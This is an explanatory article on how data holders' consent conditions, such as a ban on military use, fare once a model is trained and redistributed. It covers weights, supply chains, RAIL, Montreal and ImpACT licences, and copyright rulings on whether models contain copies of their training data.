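# Data-Holder Consent and Restrictions on How Trained Models Are Later Used

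## What a data holder controls before and after training

Data-holder consent is permission from a person or organisation for someone else to use data it controls. In artificial intelligence, the permission is usually for training, as when a hospital, publisher or mapping agency lets a developer build a model from its records. Many holders attach conditions. A hospital may allow only medical research, and a photographer may rule out advertising. These conditions are use restrictions, which limit what anyone may do with the data or anything made from it.

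Training makes a data holder's limits on later use hard to enforce. A model trained on a hospital's data works without that data, and people who have never dealt with the hospital can copy, alter and use the model. Whether the hospital's conditions still have any force then depends partly on law and partly on engineering.

A data holder is anyone who can grant or refuse access to data, including those who own no copyright in it and those whose data describes other people.

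Suppose an archive has 50,000 aerial photographs in which its staff have outlined and named each building, road and vehicle. It licenses them to a developer on the sole condition that there be no military use. The developer combines them with pictures from other sources, for a total of 5 million, and trains a vision model to find objects in images taken from above. The archive supplied 1% of the training set.

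### From data to weights

The developer's model is a neural network, a long sequence of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two of the network's nodes. Nobody writes the weights by hand. They typically start out more or less random, and the network's first guesses about a photograph are worthless. The training program shows the network a batch of photographs, compares its guesses with the labels, works out for every weight which small change would have reduced the error, and makes that change. Then it takes the next batch. In symbols:

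$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t, x_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $x_t$ for the batch of examples, $L$ for the error on that batch, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for a small number that sets the step size. When the error is low enough, the developer saves the weights to a file. The developer could then erase every photograph and the model would work just as well.

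Large models are usually trained more than once. Pre-training comes first and takes weeks or months of computation on a very broad collection of data to produce a base model. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on a smaller, specialised set, such as a collection of X-ray images. It costs far less than pre-training, so different organisations often do the two jobs. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes the usual process as training a base model on a large dataset, then fine-tuning it on something like a hospital's records to make a tool for one field.

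Developers can make a new model from an old one in several ways, which differ in what they carry over. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), a developer can fine-tune a model by changing all its weights, or by freezing them and training an adapter, a small add-on file that modifies what they do. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", so whoever trains the student needs only the teacher's answers. If a third company distilled the model belonging to the archive's customer, the student's training set might contain none of the archive's photographs, although part of what the student learned would trace back to them. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about creative work, arguing that nobody can trace the original rights holders any longer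 in second- and third-generation models trained on synthetic data.

### From weights to use

Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether by its developer or by someone else. A developer that wants others to use its model has roughly three options. It can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests over the internet. It can sell or license a copy of the weights to a particular customer. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

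Whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights matters a great deal to the archive. A developer that hosts the model can look at requests and cut a customer off. It keeps some of that control even when customers adapt the model, because the adapting can also happen on its servers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) cites two firms that fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data and describes how such firms sell the result to end users. A developer has no such control over published weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall them and that people can run them where no one is monitoring.

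Published weights are also widely reused. In *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, Rai (2026) reported the Chinese company's statement that its open Qwen family had given rise to more than 300,000 derivative models. The 3 billion downloads, over six months, are a poor guide to the number of users because automated software repeatedly fetches the same files. Records of which models derive from which are more informative. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, many of them contributed by open-source developers. Only two of its eighteen direct offspring, both fine-tuned versions, had offspring of their own, so the other 128 descendants all came from those two.

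### Who deals with whom

This chain involves five kinds of party. The data subject is the person whom personal data is about. The data holder controls access to the data, and the developer trains the model. A redistributor passes the model on, often after changing it, and a deployer puts it to use. One organisation may fill several of these roles, and a company that trains a model on its own records for its own staff may fill nearly all of them. But *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) observes that the data side alone can involve many separate creators and compilers when a collection is scraped from the web.

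Redistributors, which mainly repackage other people's models, are easy to overlook. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found from Hugging Face records that three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Much of this repackaging is quantization, which means storing each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller computer. The groups have no reason to know where the training images came from.

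The data holder normally has an agreement with one party further down the chain: the developer, or a compiler who assembles datasets for developers. Medical data shows how long the rest of the chain can be. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes patients who consent to the recording of their brain activity, repositories that share the recordings under a data-use agreement, and developers who combine them with data from elsewhere. Emotiv, a neuromarketing and consumer wellness company, has trained a model on recordings from Temple University Hospital together with its own data. The paper then gives a hypothetical case in which an academic group publishes such a model, and a surveillance firm downloads it and builds a product that tracks employees' stress and attention. It argues that neither the patients nor the academics could reasonably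 have foreseen this use, though it would be technically straightforward.

Each party in the AI supply chain knows less about the stages further from its own. The deployer knows what the model is for but little about what went into it, while an archive that supplied training data knows its own terms but nothing about the deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that no single party has a complete picture of the system or controls the whole chain.

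### Three permissions that are easy to confuse

A holder who "agrees to AI training" may have one of three permissions in mind. Access is permission to obtain, open and copy the data. Training is permission to run the learning process on it. Use is permission to run the finished model for some purpose. Granting one does not grant the next. The archive could let a historian browse its photographs but forbid training, or let a university train a model for an experiment on condition that nobody ever deploys it.

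"No military use" restricts how a model is used, but the archive's bargaining power comes earlier, when it can still refuse to hand over the files. After that, it depends on people it has not met to keep a promise about events it will probably not witness. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI and write about music and art, call consent to training a binary choice that demands a disproportionate amount of trust, because it gives the rights holder no direct control over how, where or for how long anyone uses the model. They distinguish consent to training from consent to inference (each time the model runs on a request) and consent to the spread of what the model produces. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) also separates training from what happens afterwards.

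Treating the permissions as one used to do less harm. Hanley and colleagues point out that older models needed data labelled for one task, so developers used recordings with the seizures marked to train seizure detectors, and a patient who agreed to epilepsy research could guess roughly what would come of it. They call this a structural protection. General-purpose models remove that protection because they learn from unlabelled data of all kinds and are given their tasks later. The archive never had much of this protection, even with its labels, because a system that can find vehicles from the air is as useful for choosing targets as for counting traffic.

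When twenty suppliers of a model's training data each set their own terms, it is also unclear whose terms govern the model. Hanley and colleagues propose that developers of brain models follow the strictest terms in the mixture until the field settles on something better. Under that rule, the supplier of 1% of the vision model's images could close the whole model to military customers. This would respect the archive's condition, but it would also give a developer who wants those customers a strong reason to leave out the archive's images.

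### Why weights carry no label

One might hope to open the model file and find the part that came from the archive. The arithmetic of training rules this out. Adding up all the steps gives the final weights after $T$ steps:

$$w_T = w_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L(w_t, x_t)$$

The sum can't be divided cleanly between the archive's batches and everyone else's, because the slope at each step depends on $w_t$, which depends on every batch before it. Removing one photograph early in training changes all the later corrections, including those from other people's pictures. A single step can also shift a very large number of weights slightly, so no region of the network belongs to one supplier. The saved file contains the final weights and no record of how training produced them.

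The direct way to learn what the archive contributed is to train the model again without its photographs and compare the two models. This requires a second training run, which only someone with the other 4.95 million images can do. Measuring the contribution of each of many suppliers, or of each image, takes a great many runs, which *Concept Influence* (2026) calls prohibitively expensive even for small models.

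Researchers therefore estimate the effect of training examples, most famously with influence functions, which use the slopes from training to predict how the model's answers would shift if a given example had counted for more or less. Their record is mixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found them fragile and inaccurate on larger networks, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that the estimates can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the data in a language model. They have become more practical to run, though. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) cut the storage needed by up to twenty times and was run on models of up to 70 billion weights. The largest training set it was tested on had 3.8 million examples, somewhat fewer than the invented vision model's. The method also needs the weights and the full training set, so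 the archive could not run it without the developer's help.

The published recipe for the open language model Olmo 3 shows how much of the training data a single source can supply. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the main pre-training mix as 5.93 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, made up 76.1% of the mix, while Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

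Image collections are smaller, and one holder can supply a larger share of the data. *HS-OVSeg* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an existing model on twenty collections of aerial and satellite pictures. One of them, LandCover.ai, supplied 8,387 of the 479,712 images that came with detailed outlines, or about 1.7%. The archive's 1% is realistic for a project of that sort but high for a bigger one. Its 50,000 photographs would equal about 0.1% of the 51 million satellite tiles in one pool that *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) describes, and about 0.01% of the 493 million remote-sensing images that *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports were used to train the vision model DINOv3.

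A source that makes up a small share of the training data can still have a large effect. The Olmo team held back its structured question-and-answer data for later stages of training, partly because such data tends to have an outsized impact on test results. Developers also choose how heavily to weight a source. *Olmo 3* drew 152 billion tokens from a pool of 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, so the model saw the same pages several times. If the archive's photographs were the only ones with every vehicle outlined, they could account for much of the model's skill with vehicles and very little of its skill with forests. If the archive and the developer disagreed about how much the photographs contributed, they could not settle it by examining the model's weights alone.

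### Four questions for any means of enforcement

Suppose the developer publishes its vision model. A volunteer group quantizes it, a defence contractor fine-tunes the smaller version on pictures of armoured vehicles, and an army installs the result in its drones. The archive wants its condition kept, and it might rely on a licence, a statute, a statistical test or a technical lock. How much any of these helps depends on the answers to four questions.

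1. Does the restriction bind the party that deploys the model?
2. Can anyone show that the data went into the model?
3. Can anyone see the forbidden use?
4. Is there a remedy that stops it?

The archive signed a contract with the developer but not with the army, which may not have signed one with the developer either. The condition binds the army only if each party in between passed it on, or if a legal rule applies to the model regardless of who holds it.

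The archive can easily show that the photographs went into the model if the developer admits it or has published a list of its training data. Such lists are becoming less common. In the records that Longpre and colleagues studied, models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Without a list, the archive has to find evidence in the behaviour of a model that two other parties have since altered.

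The forbidden use happens on a drone's onboard computer, which has no connection to the archive or the developer. If the army had sent its pictures to the developer's servers, there would at least be logs, but the archive would still need either a right to see them or a developer willing to check them.

A court might order the developer to pay damages. That would compensate the archive and might make the next developer more careful, but it would not stop the deployer from using the model in the drones. Stopping that use requires a measure that affects the deployer or its copy of the model, such as an order to delete the model or the loss of a service the model needs to work.

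An archive that goes to court must be able to answer yes to all four questions. A technical control can make some of them easier to answer. If the model could not run without a key that only the archive could issue, the archive would not need to prove anything about training, and withholding the key would be the remedy. But the archive would still have to find out what the contractor wanted to use the model for.

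## Licences that attach use restrictions to data and models

A flow-down clause is a standard legal device for carrying a condition like the archive's along a chain of agreements. It obliges anyone who receives a work to impose the same terms on the next recipient. Since the late 2010s, AI researchers have combined it with behavioural-use clauses, which forbid listed uses such as weaponry or surveillance. Most of the resulting licences cover models, though a few cover data. One prominent attempt to extend such terms from a dataset to the models trained on it lasted eight months.

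### The parts of a behavioural-use licence

BigScience (2022), a collaborative project on large language models, wrote a licence with use restrictions for its own model, BLOOM, and then adapted it into the Open RAIL-M, a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) for any model.

The definitions determine how far the rest of the licence reaches. "Model" means the learned weights and parameters. "Derivatives of the Model" covers modified versions and any other model built from the original's weights or outputs to perform similarly, which includes distilled models. If the archive's customer had released its vision model on these terms and a third company had distilled it, the student model would have carried the restrictions, at least on paper. "Distribution" includes running the model as an online service, so a company can't escape the terms by keeping the weights on its own servers.

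Open RAIL-M's definition of "Data" ends with "The Data is not licensed under this License." The licence therefore governs what people do with a finished model and leaves the terms on the training data to another document. The archive could not use it to license photographs, but could at most make the developer promise to release the model under that licence.

Even that would not have kept the model out of the drones, because none of the thirteen items in the licence's attachment of forbidden uses mentions weapons, war or the military. The list includes breaking the law, harming minors, defaming people, giving medical advice and predicting who will commit a crime. An archive concerned about a particular use has to read the list, because the word "responsible" in a licence's name does not show which uses it forbids.

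The flow-down clause is stricter. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in the agreement that governs it, tell later users about them and provide a copy of the licence. They may otherwise choose their own terms. If the list included a military ban, the volunteer group that shrank the vision model would owe the developer a duty to pass on the ban, and the contractor would have to accept it from the volunteers. Each promise is between the party that passes on the model and the party that receives it. The archive, which licensed only photographs, is not a party to any of these promises.

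The BigScience licence is weakest in how it handles a breach. Its copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The only termination clause ends the patent licence of someone who brings a patent suit over the model, and no clause ends the permission of someone who uses the model for a forbidden purpose. BigScience reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no way to restrict the use of a file on somebody else's computer. A lawyer could still argue that the permission was conditional from the start and that misuse forfeits it, but the outcome would depend on how courts treat such clauses. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a close reading of the wording, questions how far the drafters meant to pursue unethical uses and how far they meant only to express concern about them.

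### Data, applications, models and source code

The RAIL initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* sets two conditions for calling a licence a RAIL. The licence must forbid certain uses, and it must require everyone downstream to keep at least the same prohibitions. A suffix shows what the restrictions cover: D for data, A for an application or online service, M for a model and S for source code. The letters combine in that order, so a RAIL-MS covers a model and its code, and a RAIL-DAMS covers all four. The prefix "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that recipients may relicense it on any terms that keep the restrictions.

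The archive would need a D licence. Under the initiative's scheme, the restrictions in a D licence apply to the data and to "any derivative works". An edited photograph is plainly a derivative of the original, but whether a set of weights is a derivative of its training data is a disputed legal question, and the naming scheme doesn't settle it. The archive can't avoid the question by choosing an M licence, because the model belongs to the developer.

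Developers of tools for these licences have mostly focused on models. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) included data in its plan for an online licence generator, but the generator that went live in March 2024 offers licences only for models, source code and applications. Publishers have still put RAIL terms on datasets, about 8,000 of them on Hugging Face according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). Any of those publishers who simply attached the Open RAIL-M text used a licence that explicitly excludes data.

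### The Montreal Data License

Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019) reviewed the terms of well-known research datasets in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* and found that the terms treated "use" as a single act. Many allowed only non-commercial use, but left unclear whether that covered a company employee doing fundamental research, or a professor whose university later patented the work. The group also thought it highly uncertain whether a trained model counted as a derivative work of its data.

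The Montreal Data License explicitly states what a developer may do with a model after training it on the licensed data. These rights are separate from the rights to the data itself, which cover looking at it, labelling it, distributing it and transforming it into another form.

| Right granted | What the developer may do with the trained model | May outsiders have the model itself? |
|---|---|---|
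| Benchmark | Report how well it performed, but not reuse it | No |
| Research | Study it, but not put it or its answers to other uses | No |
| Publish | The same as for research | Yes, for research and publication only |
| Internal use | Use it and its answers for any purpose inside the organisation | No |
| Output commercialisation | Sell its answers or use them on clients' behalf | No |
| Model commercialisation | Sell or supply the model as well | Yes |

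Benjamin and colleagues illustrate the steps with a database of past share trades. A firm with research rights could build a trading model but could not trade on the model's predictions. With internal-use rights, it could use them to trade its own money. With output rights, it could sell the predictions to customers, but it would need model rights to sell the model itself.

This would have let the archive grant only output commercialisation. The developer could then have run a paid service for finding objects in aerial images, but it could not have published the weights or sold a copy of the model to the defence contractor. The army could have used the model only through the developer's service.

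The paper lists a ban on military use as an optional addition under "ethical considerations". The sample licence does less to pass such a ban on than Open RAIL-M does. Anyone who redistributes the data must keep the same terms, and anyone who receives a published research model may use it only for research or publication. A developer with model commercialisation rights must tell customers where the data came from and pass on any notices, but in the paper's own example such a developer sells models for buyers to use "in any manner they wished". Any breach ends the licence, but the sample text does not require the developer to delete models it has already trained. Benjamin and colleagues describe the rights under the licence as *in personam*, meaning that they hold only between the parties to a contract, and decline to claim that anyone owns data as such.

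### Dolma and the ImpACT licence

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), the research institute behind the Olmo language models, created the ImpACT licences, which covered both datasets and models and sorted them by risk. According to AI2, people could share a low-risk item and anything they made from it, only what they made from a medium-risk item, and neither for a high-risk item. The use restrictions applied at every risk level.

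The institute's plain-language summary listed as "data derivatives" any model trained on some or all of the data, whatever code was used, and any application containing such a model. The restrictions applied to all of these, and anyone who distributed them had to include the restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the next user. If the archive had licensed its photographs on those terms, the vision model, the contractor's version and the drone software would all have counted as derivatives and carried the restrictions, as the archive would want.

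The legal texts of AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) and *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024), both in force from 8 January 2024, define data derivatives more narrowly, as modifications of the data and derivative works that count as copyrighted works under US law. A trained model is therefore covered only if copyright law treats it as a derivative work, which is uncertain. The summary included a warning to rely on the full legal text.

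The military restrictions are in an annex called Exhibit A and are the same in both licences. Under the first item, users may not use the material or its derivatives for "military weapons purposes" or in the service of nuclear weapons. The second item prohibits use for military surveillance, including research on it. The contractor's drones would almost certainly fall under these terms, since finding armoured vehicles from the air is either targeting or surveillance. But the terms don't prohibit all military use, so an army that used the vision model to plan supply routes or map flood damage for its engineers could argue that it was within the licence.

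Dolma, a collection of 3 trillion tokens of text for training language models, was released under the ImpACT licence in August 2023 as a medium-risk item. *Dolma*, by Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues, sets out the rules in a data sheet. Nobody could redistribute the collection unchanged, and anyone who released something made from it had to pass the restrictions on to its users and file a report. To get the files from Hugging Face, users had to state their intended use in a form on AI2's *Dolma* page and tick boxes to accept the terms and certify that their answers were true. AI2 therefore had users' express agreement and a contact for legal notices, which is much more than most publishers of open data have.

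Enforcement depended mostly on what licensees reported about themselves. Before releasing a derivative, its maker had to complete a "Derivative Impact Report", which asked a few questions about what the derivative was for and how it was made. AI2 called the report a good-faith tool and said it was relying on users' honesty. The low-risk licence also protected people who reported truthfully, because any licensee who sued another party over the contents of that party's report would lose its own licence. But someone who meant to break the terms had little reason to file an honest report, and the licence gave AI2 no other regular source of information about what people were building.

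The institute had more remedies than BigScience against a violator it discovered. It could give notice, wait 30 days for the problem to be fixed, and then end the licence and name the violator on its website. The low- and high-risk texts also required a user whose licence ended to delete the original material and stop using any derivative that broke the restrictions, and the institute could ask a court to order this. Such an order would cover the model itself, but only if whoever held it had agreed to the licence.

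On 15 April 2024, Ai2 dropped its use restrictions on Dolma and moved the collection to ODC-BY, a standard open-data licence that lets anyone copy, change and share a collection if they credit it. *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used Dolma in ways Ai2 had not expected, such as guessing what data closed models had trained on, building multilingual models and testing cheaper training methods, and that these uses needed a more flexible licence. It gives no instance of misuse or enforcement. Ai2 also lifted its restrictions on existing copies and models. People who had already downloaded Dolma could treat their copies as ODC-BY, and people who had already made derivatives could keep the ImpACT terms on them or choose others.

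McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, say the change allowed the institute to release its Olmo models under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that permits any use. If that is right, the flow-down clause the institute had put on its own data would otherwise have required it to restrict those models.

Dolma was also poorly suited to this kind of control. About 78% of its tokens came from Common Crawl, which anyone can download, and most of the rest came from other public collections. The institute had also published its cleaning software. A military laboratory that disliked the terms could have rebuilt something close to Dolma without accepting them. The archive has a better chance of controlling how its data is used, provided that nobody else has outlined the same buildings and vehicles.

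### How widely people use these clauses

Behavioural-use clauses spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues (2024) found RAIL terms on 1% of licensed model repositories on Hugging Face in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24.0% (41,700 repositories) in January 2024. Much of this growth came from a few popular releases, above all the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose licence many derivative projects kept. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads.

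The 2025 count by McDuff and colleagues covered 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAIL terms applied to 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences to 61.5%. These must be percentages of the licensed repositories, since together they exceed the proportion of all repositories that had a licence, so roughly 79,000 repositories had use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues describe this as growing adoption. The number had nearly doubled in sixteen months, but the share had fallen by half.

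The same paper reports which terms people chose for their own licences. Between March 2024 and May 2025, users of the online generator made 308 licences. Every one banned use "for weaponry or warfare", but the generator adds that clause automatically, along with nine others, so it is not good evidence of what users wanted. The fifteen optional clauses are more informative. Users included the option against building military weapons or serving nuclear proliferation in 17% of the licences, and the option against military surveillance in 16%. The most popular option, against deceiving people, appeared in only 25%. McDuff and colleagues suspect that users thought a text or image generator was less likely to cause military harm, not that they thought such harm less serious. It is also possible that users saw the automatic ban on warfare and felt no need for more.

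*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Permissive open-source licences covered 61.4% of them, and 17.8% had custom licences with use restrictions. Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, came with a separate policy on prohibited uses. Google then released the next generation under Apache 2.0 and praised that licence's "well-understood terms" in its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek had similarly moved in 2025 from use restrictions on its V3 model to the permissive MIT licence on R1. Stable Diffusion also moved to an open-source licence but later returned to one with use restrictions.

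*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces licence labels along the supply chain and finds that restrictions often disappear before they reach an application.

### What developers do with restricted data

Developers who find restricted data can leave it out, or use it and explain why. The Tamil language model *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) was trained partly on a translation of Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers whose creators allow only non-commercial use and ask that models trained on it be used only for research. Its developers nonetheless released the weights under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use. They reasoned that a model trained on a dataset is neither a copy nor an adaptation of it, but called this "a position, not a settled legal question". They also warned that the Apache licence covers only their own rights and does not remove restrictions that may come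 from the training material, so people who build on the model can't be sure whether Alpaca's terms apply to them.

The Japanese project behind the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) is more cautious. It is concerned that the terms of AI models used to make a dataset might limit what the project can release. It therefore checks how each dataset was made, as far as public information allows, and drops any that relied on a model without a suitable open-source licence, even when the dataset's own licence is permissive.

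An archive might be content with a developer as careful as LLM-jp, because nobody can put its photographs to military use through a model that was never trained on them. But the archive would also contribute nothing to the uses it wanted to support. And if cautious developers avoid the photographs while others train on them anyway, the condition mainly restricts the developers most likely to have complied with it. Benjamin and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2019 about vague dataset terms, which they thought rewarded the less scrupulous.

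### Requests without a contract

Many data holders never negotiate a licence. They publish on the web and state their preferences in a form that page-collecting software can read. The oldest form is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the automated programs it does not want and the pages they should avoid. A program can ignore the file, and its operator has not agreed to follow it. In 2025 Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known licences for sharing creative work, proposed a newer form called CC Signals, which lets the keeper of a collection state what it expects in return for AI use, such as credit or a contribution.

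These preference signals are requests. They can have legal weight where a statute provides it, as European copyright law does for some machine-readable objections to data mining, but they create no contract by themselves. They also suit the archive's purpose poorly, because a robots.txt file distinguishes only between the programs that collect data. A site can block a company's crawler, but it can't admit the crawler on condition that no army uses the resulting model. A site that objects to military use will therefore probably block the crawler entirely. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* warns that mass opt-outs from AI crawlers threaten to shrink the supply of open data considerably.

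### The open-source objection

The open-source movement has opposed limits on use for decades. Its reference text, the Open Source Definition, forbids licences to discriminate against any field of endeavour, and the older free-software tradition puts first the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A ban on military use breaks both rules, whatever its motive. Chae and colleagues point out that a developer contradicts itself if it publishes a model under Apache 2.0 and adds a separate list of forbidden uses, and that the licence's broad permission will often override the list.

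The Free Software Foundation, which speaks for that older tradition, calls RAIL licences nonfree and unethical, and argues that people who want software to reduce injustice should oppose restrictions on use (summary republished in wxie, 2026, *RAIL*). Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* adds that a restriction also keeps people from using a program for the common good. For example, Open RAIL-M's ban on medical advice has no exception for a charity that runs a clinic where there is no doctor.

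In defence of RAIL licences, McDuff and colleagues (2024) argue that not every research team has the resources to write a custom contract, so without such licences the choice is often between publishing with no conditions and not publishing at all. They add that legislation moves more slowly than AI does, and that developers know the weaknesses of their own systems. A translation model with a high error rate may be fine for holiday reading but dangerous for medical records, and no general statute will set such limits for each model. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues conceded that fears that restrictive licences could slow research or cause confusion were justified, and said they wanted use clauses to be available but not compulsory.

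The case for use restrictions is stronger for a data holder than for a software developer. An archive has no duty to share its photographs, so if it would otherwise refuse access, offering conditional access leaves an AI developer no worse off. The case is much weaker for data that is already public. Dolma's terms are known to have caused problems only for researchers doing harmless work, and there is no public evidence that they ever stopped a military user.

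Both sides could agree that these licences are hard to enforce in practice. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds that RAIL licences can express ethical commitments but are "insufficient on their own" to govern what happens downstream, and McDuff and colleagues (2025) describe tools for tracking compliance as "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find a RAIL-licensed model in a company's code, but they are much less able to tell whether the company is using it to count cars or to guide a drone.

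## Whether copyright and contract carry a restriction through training

The archive can write "no military use" into a licence, but a court will enforce that term against the defence contractor or the army only if the archive has a legal claim against them. The archive could make three kinds of claim. It could argue that the model is a copy of its photographs, or a work derived from them, so that everyone who copies the model needs the archive's permission. It could argue that the developer needed permission to train and received it only on a condition. Or it could rely on the contract alone and sue whoever signed it.

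### Whether a model is a copy

The archive could directly restrict people who never agreed to its terms only if the model is legally a copy of its photographs. Copyright applies to everyone, so someone who downloads a pirated film can infringe without having agreed to anything. If the vision model legally contained the archive's photographs, the volunteers would make a copy when they quantized it, the contractor when it downloaded their version, and the army when it installed the result in its drones. Each would need a licence, and the archive could refuse one. Verfassungsblog (2025) treats whether the model is a copy as a separate question from whether the training was lawful, since it arises only once the model exists.

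Getty Images, which owns a large archive of photographs and film, raised this question in the English High Court when it sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures for training (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). It withdrew the claim that the training itself infringed its copyright, partly because it had trouble proving that any training took place in the UK. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies that someone else may have made. Getty argued that the model was such a copy.

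Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on 4 November 2025 that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article" that someone imports. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and found that Stable Diffusion never had. The weights, in her words, "do not store an infringing copy". Getty also argued more broadly from the wording of the statute, which extends to an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed. On Getty's reading, a model could be an infringing copy because of how Stability made it, regardless of what the finished model contained. The judge rejected this reading, which would have helped the archive because it doesn't depend on finding a photograph in the weights.

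A week later, on 11 November 2025, the Regional Court in Munich reached the opposite result in GEMA's case against OpenAI. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that GPT-4 and GPT-4o would produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, largely word for word, in answer to simple requests. The court concluded that the lyrics were in the models' weights. OpenAI had argued that its models hold only learned statistical relationships, but the judges thought the form of storage didn't matter if a user could retrieve the words with a prompt. They also refused to apply the European Union's exception for text and data mining. They reasoned that the exception covers copying works in order to analyse them, and that retaining a whole song in a model goes beyond analysis. The judgment was open to appeal.

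The two courts disagreed mainly on the factual question of whether the model had memorised the works. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorised a training item when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that item can be reconstructed from the model. They distinguish memorisation from extraction, in which a user sets out to get the copy, and from regurgitation, in which the model produces one regardless of the user's intent. On their account, memorisation happens during training, and a model that has memorised a work is a copy of that work even if nobody ever asks for it.

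Suppose the vision model has 300 million weights of two bytes each, or 600 megabytes in total. Divided equally among 5 million training photographs, that is 120 bytes each, which is enough for a sentence of text and far too little for a photograph. Training does not divide the space equally, however, so models memorise some items much better than others. A model can learn an item almost exactly if it appears hundreds of times in the training data. The words of a popular song are easier to memorise than most items because they are short and appear on many websites.

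The judgments are therefore easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest. Smith said that an infringing copy must have held the work at some point, and found that the model in Getty's case had not. The Munich judges found that OpenAI's models did hold the works in GEMA's case. Each court might have reached the opposite result if it had seen the evidence from the other case.

Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it in the week of 9 November 2026. According to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, Getty wanted the court to find Stability liable for infringing its copyright in the UK. A ruling that adopted Getty's broader reading would matter far more to data holders than one based on a few memorised pictures, because it could cover every work in the training set. Neither ruling would settle whether training in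 the UK needs a licence, since Getty had dropped that claim.

American judges have also disagreed, including two in the same San Francisco courthouse. In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a group of writers' claim that Meta's LLaMA models were derivative works of their books. He called the theory "nonsensical" because nobody could understand the models as an adaptation of any of the books. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed a group of artists to pursue the theory that Stable Diffusion contained their pictures in compressed form. On Chhabria's view, AI2's ImpACT licences would not have applied to most models trained on Dolma, because the licences' legal text left the question to copyright law.

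*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts that US courts will find a copy of a work inside a model only when users can easily get the work back out. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented AI developers including Stability AI and Meta in such cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026. He and Cooper find the likely result unsatisfying as policy. It would be worse for the archive, because a developer could reduce its legal risk by making training photographs harder to extract, which would do nothing to stop an army from using the model.

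### Whether training needs permission

A copyright licence is a promise not to object to a use that the licensor could otherwise prevent. If the law already lets a developer train on the archive's photographs, the developer doesn't need a licence and has no reason to accept its conditions. An archive's bargaining power therefore depends on the rules for using copyrighted works without permission, even if the archive never goes to court.

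In the EU, the main rule is Article 4 of the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. It lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Lawyers have argued for years about whether this covers training a generative model. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, said that it generally does.

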